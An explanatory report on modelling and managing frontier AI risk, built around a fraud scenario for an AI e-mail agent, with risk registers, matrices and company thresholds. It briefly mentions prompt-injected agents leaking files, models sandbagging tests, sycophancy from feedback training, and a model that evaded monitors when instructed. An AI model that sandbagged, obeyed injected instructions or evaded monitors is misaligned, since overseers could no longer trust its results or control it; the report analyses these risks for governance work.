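
A Bayesian network can represent this as a diagram of events joined by arrows, in which the probability of each event depends on the events that point to it. "Skill" would have one arrow to the sign-up check and another to monitoring. The analyst can also reason backwards from evidence. For example, a criminal has a 50% chance of being skilled before the check, but one who passes it has a 45 in 50, or 90%, chance.

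The arrows can't form a loop, however, so a basic network can't show criminals adapting to a filter while the developer adapts to the criminals. The number of probabilities also grows quickly. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024, one for each combination. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on which type of diagram suits which AI risk. If two groups model the same danger in different ways, their answers are difficult to compare.

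### Calculating expected harm

Expected harm is the average harm to expect over a period, usually a year. The basic formula is

expected harm = sum over all scenarios of (probability × severity)

When something can happen many times a year, analysts use the expected number of times in place of the probability. For deliberate misuse, Murray and colleagues divide that number into three parts, so the harm from one scenario is

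actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

For the fraud scenario, with invented numbers:

| | Before the AI model | With the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Campaigns per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Campaigns that succeed | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $1 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $45 million |

The $25 million increase is the marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to the baseline. If safeguards remove 80% of it, $5 million remains. If the developer instead uses the Bayesian network's estimate that 32% of criminals get through, $8 million remains.

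Suppose hidden instructions make agents leak private files 50 times a year, at an average cost of $40,000 per leak. This scenario adds $2 million, bringing the total for the two scenarios to $7 million when the 80% figure is used. The total leaves out any scenario the team hasn't thought of, however dangerous it is.

The developer could probably count last year's frauds, but the 3% success rate is a guess about how criminals will use a new tool. Changing only that guess gives:

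| Success rate with the AI model | Expected loss | Increase over baseline | Left after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $30 million | $10 million | $2 million |
| 3% | $45 million | $25 million | $5 million |
| 4% | $60 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| 6% | $90 million | $70 million | $14 million |

Doubling the rate from 3% to 6% doubles the expected loss but nearly triples the increase over the baseline, because the baseline stays at $20 million. Marginal risk is therefore more sensitive than total risk to a bad guess about the rate, and companies usually care about marginal risk when they decide whether to release a model.

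An estimate of average losses can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one successful fraud in 1,000 brings down a payment company and costs $1 billion. Including such cases would raise the average loss per successful fraud from $1 million to about $2 million and double the expected harm. With 45 successful frauds a year, one this large would happen only about once in 22 years. An expert who had worked in the field for a decade might never have seen one and might leave it out of the estimate.

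### SaferAI's cyber risk models

Researchers at SaferAI have tried to estimate the values in such a formula for real crimes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents risk models for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and measures harm as yearly economic damage.

They first estimated the baseline without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. They divided each attack into stages and estimated the chance of success at each one. An expert then reviewed each model. To test this step, they gave one reviewer 12 probabilities after falsifying three of them, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since it involved one person and three errors. The cyber report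 also acknowledges that reviewers who receive a finished model may stay too close to its numbers.

Estimating the effect of AI was harder because no data connect a model's test scores to the crimes people commit with it. The researchers used two public tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench, and chose five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They asked experts to assume that a given task was the hardest an AI system could reliably solve and that the criminals had full access to the system. The experts then estimated how many groups would attack, how often, how likely they would be to succeed at each stage, and how much damage each successful attack would do. An analyst can use these answers to look up a risk estimate for a new model from its test score.

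Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth was between them. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by experienced forecasters, and answered again on their own. One scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, needed about 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round (ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until they pay).

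The researchers combined the experts' answers with a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run picks an expert at random, draws one value for each quantity from the ranges that expert gave, and calculates the loss. In the fraud example, one run might draw 13 campaigns and a 2.4% success rate, for a loss of about $31 million, and the next might draw 17 campaigns and a 3.5% success rate, for a loss of about $60 million. After many runs, the analyst can see the range of losses and how often they exceed a given amount.

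Human experts had time for only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers told an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

### What the cyber models found

The best AI systems of October 2025 raised expected losses above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for amateur phishing, because AI can write personalized messages and gather information about the targets. The estimates rose considerably further for a hypothetical AI system that could solve every task in the two tests. In some scenarios AI mainly led to more attacks, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

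Expected losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The AI estimator's rationale was that current AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, which is at least possible. But its ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowered the averages. That part of the fall came from the estimation method and is not evidence about crime.

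The researchers could compare human and AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but those of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates widens such gaps. If three quantities are each half as large, their product is an eighth as large. The human and AI estimates of the total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten in places. This is a serious problem for the other eight scenarios, which have no human estimates of AI's effect to compare against. Murray and colleagues say their totals may be systematically too low.

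The human answers had problems too. One expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts who disagreed with the rest of the group would also have been wise to give wider ranges, but only some did.

The models also assume that criminals have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve, which makes the estimates too high. Other simplifications make the estimates too low, because the models handle rare, very expensive attacks poorly and set the chance of success by any unlisted route to zero. If testers underestimate what an AI system can do, perhaps because the system deliberately does badly on tests, the estimates based on its scores will be too low in all nine models.

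The cyber report advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and that seems right. Cybercrime is one of the easier risks to model because there are records of past attacks, while loss of control has no baseline.

### What companies publish

Safety frameworks contain much less than this. In the study of twelve frameworks by Stelling and colleagues, Meta scored highest on risk modelling with 41%, followed by xAI with 31% and Anthropic with 29%. No other company scored above 18%. The parts of the score show how the two leaders differ:

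| Part of the score | Weight | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses and publishes risk models | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| Explains its method and priorities | 40% | 39% | 2% |
| Has outsiders validate the models | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | | 41% | 31% |

Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and gives threat scenarios for each. In one, an AI system breaks into a well-protected corporate network without human help and holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable secrets. Meta also says that the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional would make this possible, so testers can see why a particular test matters. But the scenario doesn't specify who the attacker is or how likely the attack is to succeed.

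xAI describes a pathway to a biological or chemical weapon in five steps. Stelling and colleagues call this the leading practice in the industry and the only risk model that any framework publishes. Breaking the pathway into steps is useful because the company can look for the ones where an attacker most needs help and put its safeguards there. xAI's weakness is that it barely explains how it arrived at the pathway, so outsiders can't tell whether it considered others.

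None of the twelve companies publishes a probability or severity score for any of its risk models. Cohere rates harms from low to very high, but it doesn't apply the ratings to scenarios. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability, much as in failure mode and effects analysis, but it doesn't seem to connect the result to any scenario either. Both companies therefore rate risks without a written account of how the harm would happen, so two employees could give a risk the same score for different reasons.

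Companies have good reason to withhold some details of their risk models, since a detailed account of how to make a weapon would help anyone who wanted one. SaferAI's criterion allows for redactions. A company could still publish the general steps, the kind of attacker it has in mind and a range for the probability, because these would be of little use to a terrorist.

Meta has revised its approach since the study scored its Frontier AI Framework. The AGORA database of AI policies dates that framework, listed as *Meta Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)*, to 3 February 2025. In that version, Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* requires validated safeguards when a model would "substantially contribute" to one. This should cover more cases, because a model can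 contribute a great deal to an attack that was already possible without it. Meta also lists outcomes that need more threat modelling before it can measure them rigorously, which is sensible provided that the modelling is done.

### The dispute over numbers

Critics of quantitative risk models worry that a precise figure will look more reliable than it is. Touzet and colleagues, who favour using numbers, also warn that people tend to give numerical indicators too much weight, even when their accuracy is doubtful. For example, a board that reads "$5 million" may forget that the figure is based on a guessed success rate.

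Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily improve it. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe doubted that complex models were worthwhile with so little data, and thought that the extra detail could create a false sense of accuracy. One reason is that the quantities in a model affect one another, and going from five quantities to ten raises the number of possible pairs from ten to 45. Most current models treat these quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one stage of an attack will probably be good at others. The workshop participants also pointed out that many estimates are lower bounds, because they cover only the scenarios that somebody has modelled.

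Nobody can check the most important estimates the way an insurer checks a flood model against decades of floods, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. The models are meant to help prevent the events that would create one.

Supporters reply that companies already make these guesses without writing them down. A company that decides a model gives no "meaningful" help to criminals has assumed something about how many criminals there are, how often they succeed and how much difference the model makes, perhaps without considering each separately. If it gives a number for each, a critic can argue that 3% should be 6%, and both sides can see how much that changes the risk estimate.

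Some numerical predictions can also be checked against later data. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and crime figures show no rise, somebody should review the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove. One of their models predicts that each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, and they expect the increase to be large enough for security companies to see. AI is improving so quickly that it would be hard to tell which system caused the increase, but the prediction is still more testable than most qualitative judgements.

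Both sides have a point, and how much each matters depends on what the company wants to do with the result. Suppose the fraud team is choosing between a safeguard that cuts campaigns from 15 to 12 per group and one that cuts the success rate from 3% to 2.5%. Limiting campaigns would save $9 million a year, and lowering the success rate would save $7.5 million. If each fraud really costs $10 million, ten times the team's estimate, the savings become $90 million and $75 million, so the team can still reasonably choose to limit campaigns.

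The same error would be a serious problem if the company wanted to show that expected losses were below a fixed limit. Jackson and colleagues make a similar distinction and suggest building several models with different assumptions, then checking whether they rank the options in the same order, even if their totals differ. If the rankings differ, the team knows which assumption to investigate.

A company can also use broad ranges. The British government's National Risk Register plots threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. Wisakanto and colleagues propose a method for AI that uses bands that each span orders of magnitude. Saying that a harm has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of happening this year is less precise than saying 0.4%, but it often better reflects what people know, and it is far more informative than "low".

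### When a plain scenario is enough

A team should write the scenario before deciding whether to quantify it. Jackson et al. and Murray et al. agree that building a risk model is useful even without numbers, because it reveals hidden assumptions, missing evidence and the steps where a safeguard would help most.

The team can often stop at the scenario. The developer could add a cap on reminders in an afternoon, which is less time than it would take to estimate the yearly cost of angry customers. A scenario is also enough to decide what to test. If the team knows that the attacker needs the agent to answer questions convincingly, it can measure how well the agent does so.

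Some harms are so severe that a company should require safeguards against them without waiting for a probability estimate. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. An AI company could likewise require at least two independent barriers on any plausible route to a mass-casualty weapon, without first settling whether the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Proving that the barriers work would be harder than in a reactor, because developers don't fully understand how their models reach their outputs.

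Numerical estimates are worth making when a decision is expensive and the answer isn't obvious, such as when choosing between two costly safeguards, deciding whether to delay a release, or checking a model against a stated limit on risk. The developer of the e-mail agent might spend a day estimating rough ranges for the fraud scenario and find that monitoring matters much more than sign-up checks. If doubling or halving any one of the guesses doesn't change that conclusion, the developer can start work on the monitoring. Otherwise, it knows which guess to spend money on improving.

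## The risk register

A risk register is a maintained record of identified risks, with their causes, controls, owners, status and history. The e-mail agent's developer now has a list of hazards, a fraud scenario and a rough estimate of the losses to enter in one. A year from now, the analyst who made the estimate may have left, and the sales team may want to drop the sign-up check because it puts customers off. The register should record why the check exists and what would happen without it.

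Campos and colleagues recommend that AI developers keep a continuously updated risk register where any employee can look up the status of a risk. They suggest six fields for each risk: its owner, its level before and after safeguards, the key risk indicators, the safeguards with their key control indicators, a rule that links the two kinds of indicator, and an action plan with deadlines and resources. The recorded risk level is that of the company's riskiest model, so one entry can cover several models.

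It also makes sense for each entry to list the assumptions behind its estimate, so that a later reader can tell when the estimate has gone out of date, and to record how the team found the risk, so that the company can learn which search methods are worth using.

### A filled-in entry

Each entry starts by stating the risk in one sentence. In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe a register for AI agents they developed at GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. They advise wording every risk the same way, with the part of the system it comes from, the type of failure (the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool breaks) and the listed kind of harm it leads to. "Fraud" would not qualify, because it gives only the harm.

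The agent's fraud hazard does not fit this scheme well, because the agent does what its customer wants. The closest match is manipulation by an outsider, but that applies only if the customer counts as an outsider. The three-part wording is therefore more useful as a guide for writing clear entries than as a test for rejecting them.

With invented names, dates and targets, and figures from the fraud model in the previous section, the entry might look like this:

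| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | Criminals open an account as a small firm and use the agent to pose as suppliers, so that businesses pay invoices into the criminals' account |
| Source | Persuasive writing combined with running code and sending e-mail |
| Scenario | Three experienced invoice fraudsters who can't program; full version in the fraud model |
| How the team found it | Aspect-oriented hazard analysis; an earlier SWIFT session missed it |
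| Assumptions | 100 criminal groups; 3% of campaigns succeed; half of the criminals are skilled |
| Controls | Sign-up check; monitoring of accounts |
| Before controls | 25 extra successful frauds a year (range 10 to 40), about $1 million each |
| After controls | 8 extra successful frauds a year (range 3 to 13), about $1 million each |
| Key risk indicator | New accounts that write to more than 500 strangers in a week: 12 last month |
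| Key control indicator | Share of staged frauds that the controls stop: 68% |
| Link between indicators | Above 20 such accounts a month, the controls must stop 80% of staged frauds |
| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of account security |
| Action plan | Limit how many strangers a new account can write to, by 1 June; two engineers |
| Status | Open, treatment under way |
| Next review | 1 September, or sooner after a new model, a new tool or a confirmed fraud |
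| History | 3 March: a fraud investigator reports the risk. 17 March: the screening group opens the entry. 20 April: the owner raises the estimate after controls from 5 frauds to 8 |

The last line of the history needs a note explaining that the team corrected its first estimate in April to account for overlap between the controls. Without that note, a manager comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that the controls had got worse and blame the monitoring team.

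### From first report to closure

Anyone in the company should be able to raise a risk, including the people who answer customer complaints. A one-sentence description and a reason for concern are enough at first.

A small group then screens the report, checking whether the register already covers the risk and deciding whether a full analysis is worthwhile. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting criteria for this decision in advance, such as plausibility, severity, measurability and immediacy. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support. This keeps speculation out of a list that many teams have to use, but it suits frontier developers poorly, because their newest models may be dangerous in ways that nobody has yet studied or experienced.

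Difficulty of measurement is also a doubtful reason to drop a risk. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) quotes the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, which calls for organisations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) applies the same framework to general-purpose models and includes tracking risks that have no metric yet. The screening group could add such a risk to the register with its likelihood blank and a date for trying again to estimate it.

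Once the group takes on a risk, it names an owner, who proposes one of the four responses the profile lists: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. The agent's developer could improve its monitoring, buy insurance, stop the agent from writing to strangers, or accept the remaining frauds. Insurance would spread the cost, but just as many businesses would be cheated, so the estimate after controls should stay at eight. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues don't count transfer or acceptance as mitigation.

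Risk owners should record the risks they accept. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, notes that developers of safety-critical systems have to document everything they do about residual risk. In its example, a developer trains a model on human feedback to refuse requests for help with weapons, then adds another kind of training to catch harmful answers that still get through. The feedback training may make the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell users what they want to hear, and the risk owner may accept that. A control can thus create a new risk, which should get its own entry in the register.

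Companies should review register entries after certain events as well as on a schedule. NVIDIA repeats its risk assessments when a technology matures, when engineers significantly modify a component, when operating conditions change, or when a hazard occurs often or severely. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. That is reasonable for a report on one model, which the next report will largely replace. But a more capable model is one of the best reasons to review an entry about fraud, because it might, for example, write convincing Finnish where the old one made obvious mistakes.

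The owner closes an entry when the hazard no longer exists, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the product. If controls work well, the owner lowers the risk estimate but keeps the entry open, because staff are likely to stop testing a control once nobody is tracking the risk it addresses.

### Keeping rejected risks on record

Suppose somebody reports that the agent might send money to the wrong account. The screening group rejects the report because the agent can't make payments. It records the reason, the date and who decided, and notes that the question should be reopened if anyone plans to give the agent access to a bank account. A year later, a product manager who proposes that access searches the register for "payment" and finds the entry. If the group had deleted the report, the company would have to rely on somebody remembering it.

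Campos and colleagues want developers to justify and document every risk they exclude. Few companies' frameworks do so. A register would make this gap easier to close, since the company would record its reasons when it made each decision and would only have to edit them for publication. It would also expose weak reasons. If a company gives lack of evidence as its reason for all thirty exclusions, an auditor can ask who was responsible for looking for evidence.

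OpenAI already does something similar for the risks it accepts. Before it deploys a model under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents why the remaining risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. It could do the same for the risks it leaves off its lists.

### What AI companies keep

Stelling and colleagues also scored how companies track risks. OpenAI and NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 50%. These scores are high for that study, but OpenAI and NVIDIA earned theirs for very different things.

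*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's repository of potential hazards. The company built it from consultations, market data and public incident databases, and mapped each hazard to assets such as a model or its input data. A team with a new product can look up the hazards for the assets it uses. NVIDIA considers this approach suitable for products with well-defined abilities and a known use. For frontier models, which NVIDIA said it was not developing, it would add stress tests against extreme but plausible scenarios.

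The company also publishes a template with one example filled in. The asset is a model, the source of the hazard is an adversarial prompt, and the hazard is disinformation. The risk score is 49 before controls and 5 after the team blocks toxic prompts, limits the rate of requests and adds a hidden watermark. The template has no column for an owner, a review date or a status.

The score of 49 also can't be right. NVIDIA calculates risk as

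frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four factors can be 0.5, 1 or 2. The highest possible score is 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 and the next highest is 48, so any total between them is a mistake. Such a mistake hardly matters in a template, but in a working register somebody would have to spot it, which is much easier if the entry shows the five scores behind the total. The formula leaves out how many people a hazard would hurt, so a false rumour about one shop could get the same score as a false rumour about a national election.

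OpenAI's 75% is based on its evaluations, which show whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted under a voluntary international scheme, adds that the company uses a scorecard to record capability levels and the risk that remains after mitigation.

An evaluation score is a key risk indicator, which is only one field of a register entry, so tracking evaluations does only part of a register's job. If the agent's developer had only a chart of how persuasively each new model writes, it could see the danger growing, but not that the head of account security had resigned or that nobody had tested the sign-up check since spring. The chart would also omit any risk that has no evaluation.

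Besides scores, OpenAI writes a report on each model its Frontier Governance Framework covers and publishes a changelog when it makes material changes to the framework. These documents are organized around models and policies, so readers have to piece together the history of any one risk from successive reports. The framework doesn't mention a risk register or a named owner for each risk, though OpenAI may have both internally. A full register would need to combine a list of hazards like NVIDIA's with measurements like OpenAI's.

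Shared catalogues can supply the first draft of a register. IBM's *AI Atlas Nexus Quickstart* introduces a tool that combines several public risk lists, including the MIT repository, and links risks to recommended actions and model evaluations. Khoo and colleagues offer a draft register for AI agents that supports each risk with a real incident or an academic study. A company would still have to add its own controls, estimates and owners.

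### Risk matrices

Many registers sort risks with a matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one axis and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, and managers deal with the highest-rated risks first.

Suppose medium likelihood starts at a 33% chance per year, and medium severity covers losses from $1 million to $10 million. The matrix rates a risk as medium if its likelihood and severity are both medium, and as low if one is medium and the other is low.

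| | False promises of refunds | Leaked customer files |
|---|---|---|
| Chance this year | 40% (medium) | 30% (low) |
| Loss if it happens | $1.2 million (medium) | $9 million (medium) |
| Rating | Medium | Low |
| Expected loss | $0.48 million | $2.7 million |

The developer would deal with the refunds first, although the expected loss from leaked files is more than five times as large.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved that matrices can make such errors. According to the blog Eight to Late (2009), these errors become more common when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that likelier risks tend to be milder. A random ranking can then be more accurate than the matrix. If every pair of risks were like the two above, tossing a coin would put about half of the pairs in the right order, while the matrix would get every pair wrong.

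This is a serious problem for AI companies because their risks probably follow that pattern. Models make small mistakes every day, while a catastrophe would be rare. The top severity band is also likely to be very wide. If it starts at $10 million, a $20 million fraud and a $300 billion failure of the payment system will fall in the same row.

The remedy is to record the estimated ranges in each entry and rank risks by them, as far as they can be estimated. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, who examined Cox's criticism of matrices using data on infections from tainted blood, accept that a matrix can still help people discuss risks and tell high risks from low ones. But companies should not use a matrix to decide which of two similar risks gets funding.

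### Risks that interact

A register lists risks one at a time, which makes it easy to treat them as separate. Suppose the developer can afford two of three improvements. On its own, a stricter sign-up check would save $10 million a year, better monitoring $9 million, and a filter for hidden instructions $4 million. If the developer chose the two with the largest individual savings, it would pick the check and the monitoring. But those two catch many of the same criminals, so together they might save only $12 million a year, while the check and the filter would save $14 million.

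Cox (2009) also argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* that when the benefits of different measures are uncertain but correlated, as they often are, picking from the top of a priority list is not a reliable way to choose the best combination. For instance, two safeguards that depend on the same classifier will both fail if somebody finds a way around it. Each entry should therefore link to others with the same cause or control, and whoever sets the budget should compare combinations of measures.

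Criminals also react to what the developer does. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that methods designed for engineered systems are generally unjustified for terrorism, because terrorists gather information and research different attacks before they choose one. Fraudsters do much the same. If the agent's developer blocks messages about new bank details, some groups will switch to fake refunds, which will raise the likelihood in another entry. The owners of misuse risks need to review their entries together soon after any major change in the controls.

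### Registers that become paperwork

The most familiar failure is a register that people fill in and then ignore. Risk owners copy last quarter's text, change the date and leave the rating at medium. Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can quickly become "purely performative".

They propose internal and external audits. An auditor could pick ten entries from the register and ask to see each control working. The auditor could also check whether recent incidents appear in the register. If half the incidents have no entry, the company needs to search for risks more thoroughly, even if its existing entries are in good order.

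Other industries provide precedents for such checks. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, and US law requires them to disclose their risks in annual reports. This shows that large companies can run and pay for the process, but not that audited registers prevent accidents. The subject has received little attention in frontier AI. Ziosi and colleagues left recording and reporting out of their research agenda to keep its scope manageable.

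Some registers fail because the listed owner of a risk has no power to act on it. If Helen Marsh can't get two engineers or delay a launch, she can only keep updating the entry. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* finds that risk management standards require adequate resources, while most companies' frameworks are vague about them or don't address them. The action plan should therefore state the staff and money the company has committed, so that a reviewer can see when an owner has neither.

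### What a company could publish

A company has to describe its weak controls frankly in the register, so it can't publish the whole document. METR's (2025) example safety framework has separate headings for record keeping and public documentation. The British government's National Risk Register is public and includes malicious attacks, which suggests that a useful public version is possible even for threats from people who will read it.

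For the fraud entry, the developer could publish the one-sentence risk, the general type of each control, the owner's job title, the status, the date of the last review and a broad range for the remaining harm. It could also publish most exclusions with their reasons. It should withhold the detailed scenario, the share of staged frauds that get through and the exact triggers for monitoring. If criminals knew that the developer looks for accounts that write to more than 500 strangers a week, they would stay below that limit.

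## Thresholds and risk tolerance

The fraud entry in the register puts the losses that remain after safeguards at about $8 million a year. Its owner, Helen Marsh, can't decide whether that is low enough, because the developer has never stated how much loss it will accept. Frontier AI companies are mostly in the same position. They have set capability thresholds, but the frameworks that SaferAI scored contain no limit that combines the severity of a harm with its probability.

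### Why companies measure capability instead of risk

Before release, the e-mail agent's developer can't know how many criminals will use it or how much money they will steal, and can test only how much the agent would help them. A capability threshold therefore uses capability, which a company can measure early, as a proxy for risk.

The substitute works well for the lowest scores. If a model can't help with fraud at all, it doesn't matter how many criminals use it. Above that point, the same score can correspond to very different levels of risk, as it did for the two hospital groups. Releasing a model to 100 million anonymous people, for example, is far more dangerous than releasing it to 1,000 customers whose identities the developer has checked.

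Risk can also rise while a model's test score stays the same, for instance if criminals get better at using the model. OpenAI partly accounts for this by treating any one round of tests as a lower bound on what users may later get a model to do. But most companies don't describe how they would notice changes in the outside world. Nine of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed score 10% or less for monitoring such changes. Google DeepMind scores highest, at 50%, because it considers information that doesn't come from testing the model.

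### How aviation and nuclear power set limits

Aviation regulators limit each type of catastrophic failure to one per billion flight hours. They derived this limit from an overall target of no more than one catastrophic accident from system failures per 10 million flight hours, which they divided equally among the about 100 possible failures of this kind they assumed an airliner has. Engineers therefore have a numerical limit to design to before a part is built.

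Britain's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly risk that an accident kills a particular person living near a site. It normally considers a risk above 1 in 10,000 intolerable, and it seldom asks for further improvements below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. If 10,000 people each faced the higher risk, accidents would kill an average of one of them a year, compared with one a century at the lower risk.

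Engineers can't observe these rates directly for a new design, so they calculate them from the failure rates of components. AI developers don't have comparable data. But a stated limit still separates the question of how much risk people should have to accept from the question of whether a particular aircraft or reactor is below that level. The public and its regulators have a claim to answer the first question, while answering the second takes engineering expertise. When an AI company sets a capability threshold, it answers both at once, and outsiders can't tell how much risk the company decided to accept.

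### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's High threshold for biology applies to a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. "Counterfactual" means help they could not have got from the tools of 2021, but OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful". Suppose 1 novice in 100 could complete the work without the model. If 2 in 100 could do it with the model, the success rate would double, but 98 would still fail. If 20 in 100 could do it, most people would call the help meaningful. Careful testers could disagree about whether results between these two meet the threshold. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for putting numbers on their capability thresholds.

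OpenAI's testers do use numbers, but they attach them to individual tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released in September, reports a test of 156 questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI set the mark at 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 48.4%. In one test for the higher Critical threshold, the model has to predict how mutations change a protein's activity. OpenAI chose a provisional mark of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that the choice was difficult. Astra's best score was 0.40.

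Readers can check a score against a threshold like OpenAI's 0.60. But nobody has linked 0.60 to a particular chance of an attack, so if OpenAI raised the threshold to 0.70, readers wouldn't know how much more risk it had accepted.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is more precise. Models cross it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for up to five times what those staff cost. They also cross it if the rate of AI progress doubles, provided that automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to speed up further.

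In Anthropic's example of the doubling, effective scale (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) normally improves ninefold in a year, so a year at double speed brings two years' progress, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might achieve much less.

The threshold is hard to apply because Anthropic has to compare the current pace of progress with both the pace it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations, in each case without significant help from AI. As AI does more of the research, the expected pace becomes more of a guess. In July 2026 Anthropic also decided that steady progress that would have slowed without AI would not cross the threshold, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

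OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement has a similar timing problem. One way to cross it is to produce each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (OpenAI's example is four weeks) and to keep that up for several months. If it took three months to confirm this, OpenAI would already have about three new generations by the time it knew it had crossed the threshold. OpenAI calls this speedup a lagging indicator and pairs it with an earlier sign, a research agent better than any human scientist.

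### The tiers in OpenAI's 2026 framework

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sorts models into three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. The top cyber tier repeats the Critical threshold of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A model reaches this tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets. OpenAI says its system of cyber tiers "seeks to quantify" capability, but the published descriptions don't specify how many systems count as "many".

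The tiers for loss of control are harder still to test. One criterion for the second tier is that a model can reliably avoid detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Testers can check for this by instructing the model to evade their monitors. They can't wait for it to do so unprompted, because they wouldn't notice if it succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that the model sometimes evaded monitors when instructed to.

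OpenAI's framework covers, among other severe harms, the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to losses of $1 billion, in a single incident. These figures define which harms OpenAI's staff should consider, but they don't set a risk tolerance because they have no probability attached.

Suppose analysts estimate that one model has a 1 in 20 chance of contributing to such an incident in the next year, and another has a 1 in 200,000 chance. Both risks fit the definition, but almost nobody would treat the two models alike. OpenAI writes that it estimates probability as well as severity for three of its four categories and considers both when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. It may have a limit in mind, but it says publicly only that the risk must stay within "acceptable levels", so a reader can't tell whether 1 in 200 would be acceptable.

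A risk tolerance might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people, and at most a 1 in a million chance of one that kills more than 5,000. It would also have to specify whether it applies to each company or to the whole industry. If ten companies each stayed just within the 1 in 10,000 limit, the chance of at least one such incident would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. Aviation regulators solved this problem by dividing a total allowable risk among 100 possible failures, but nobody has set a total for the AI industry.

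### How the companies scored

Meta scores highest for setting a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other companies score below 10%. On one part of the score, describing the outcomes it wants to prevent, Meta gets 75%. One of these outcomes is widespread economic damage through "scaled long-form fraud and scams", which closely fits the e-mail agent. xAI gets 50% on the same part for a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

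No company scores above 10% for expressing its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Almost all score zero for consulting outsiders or the public about how much risk is acceptable, although the public would bear most of that risk.

No company scores above 10% on numerical targets for its safeguards against misuse either. Stelling and colleagues suggest, for example, a target of jailbreaks succeeding less than 1% of the time. Numerical targets for security against theft are a partial exception, as Google DeepMind scores 50% for referring to a published scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND.

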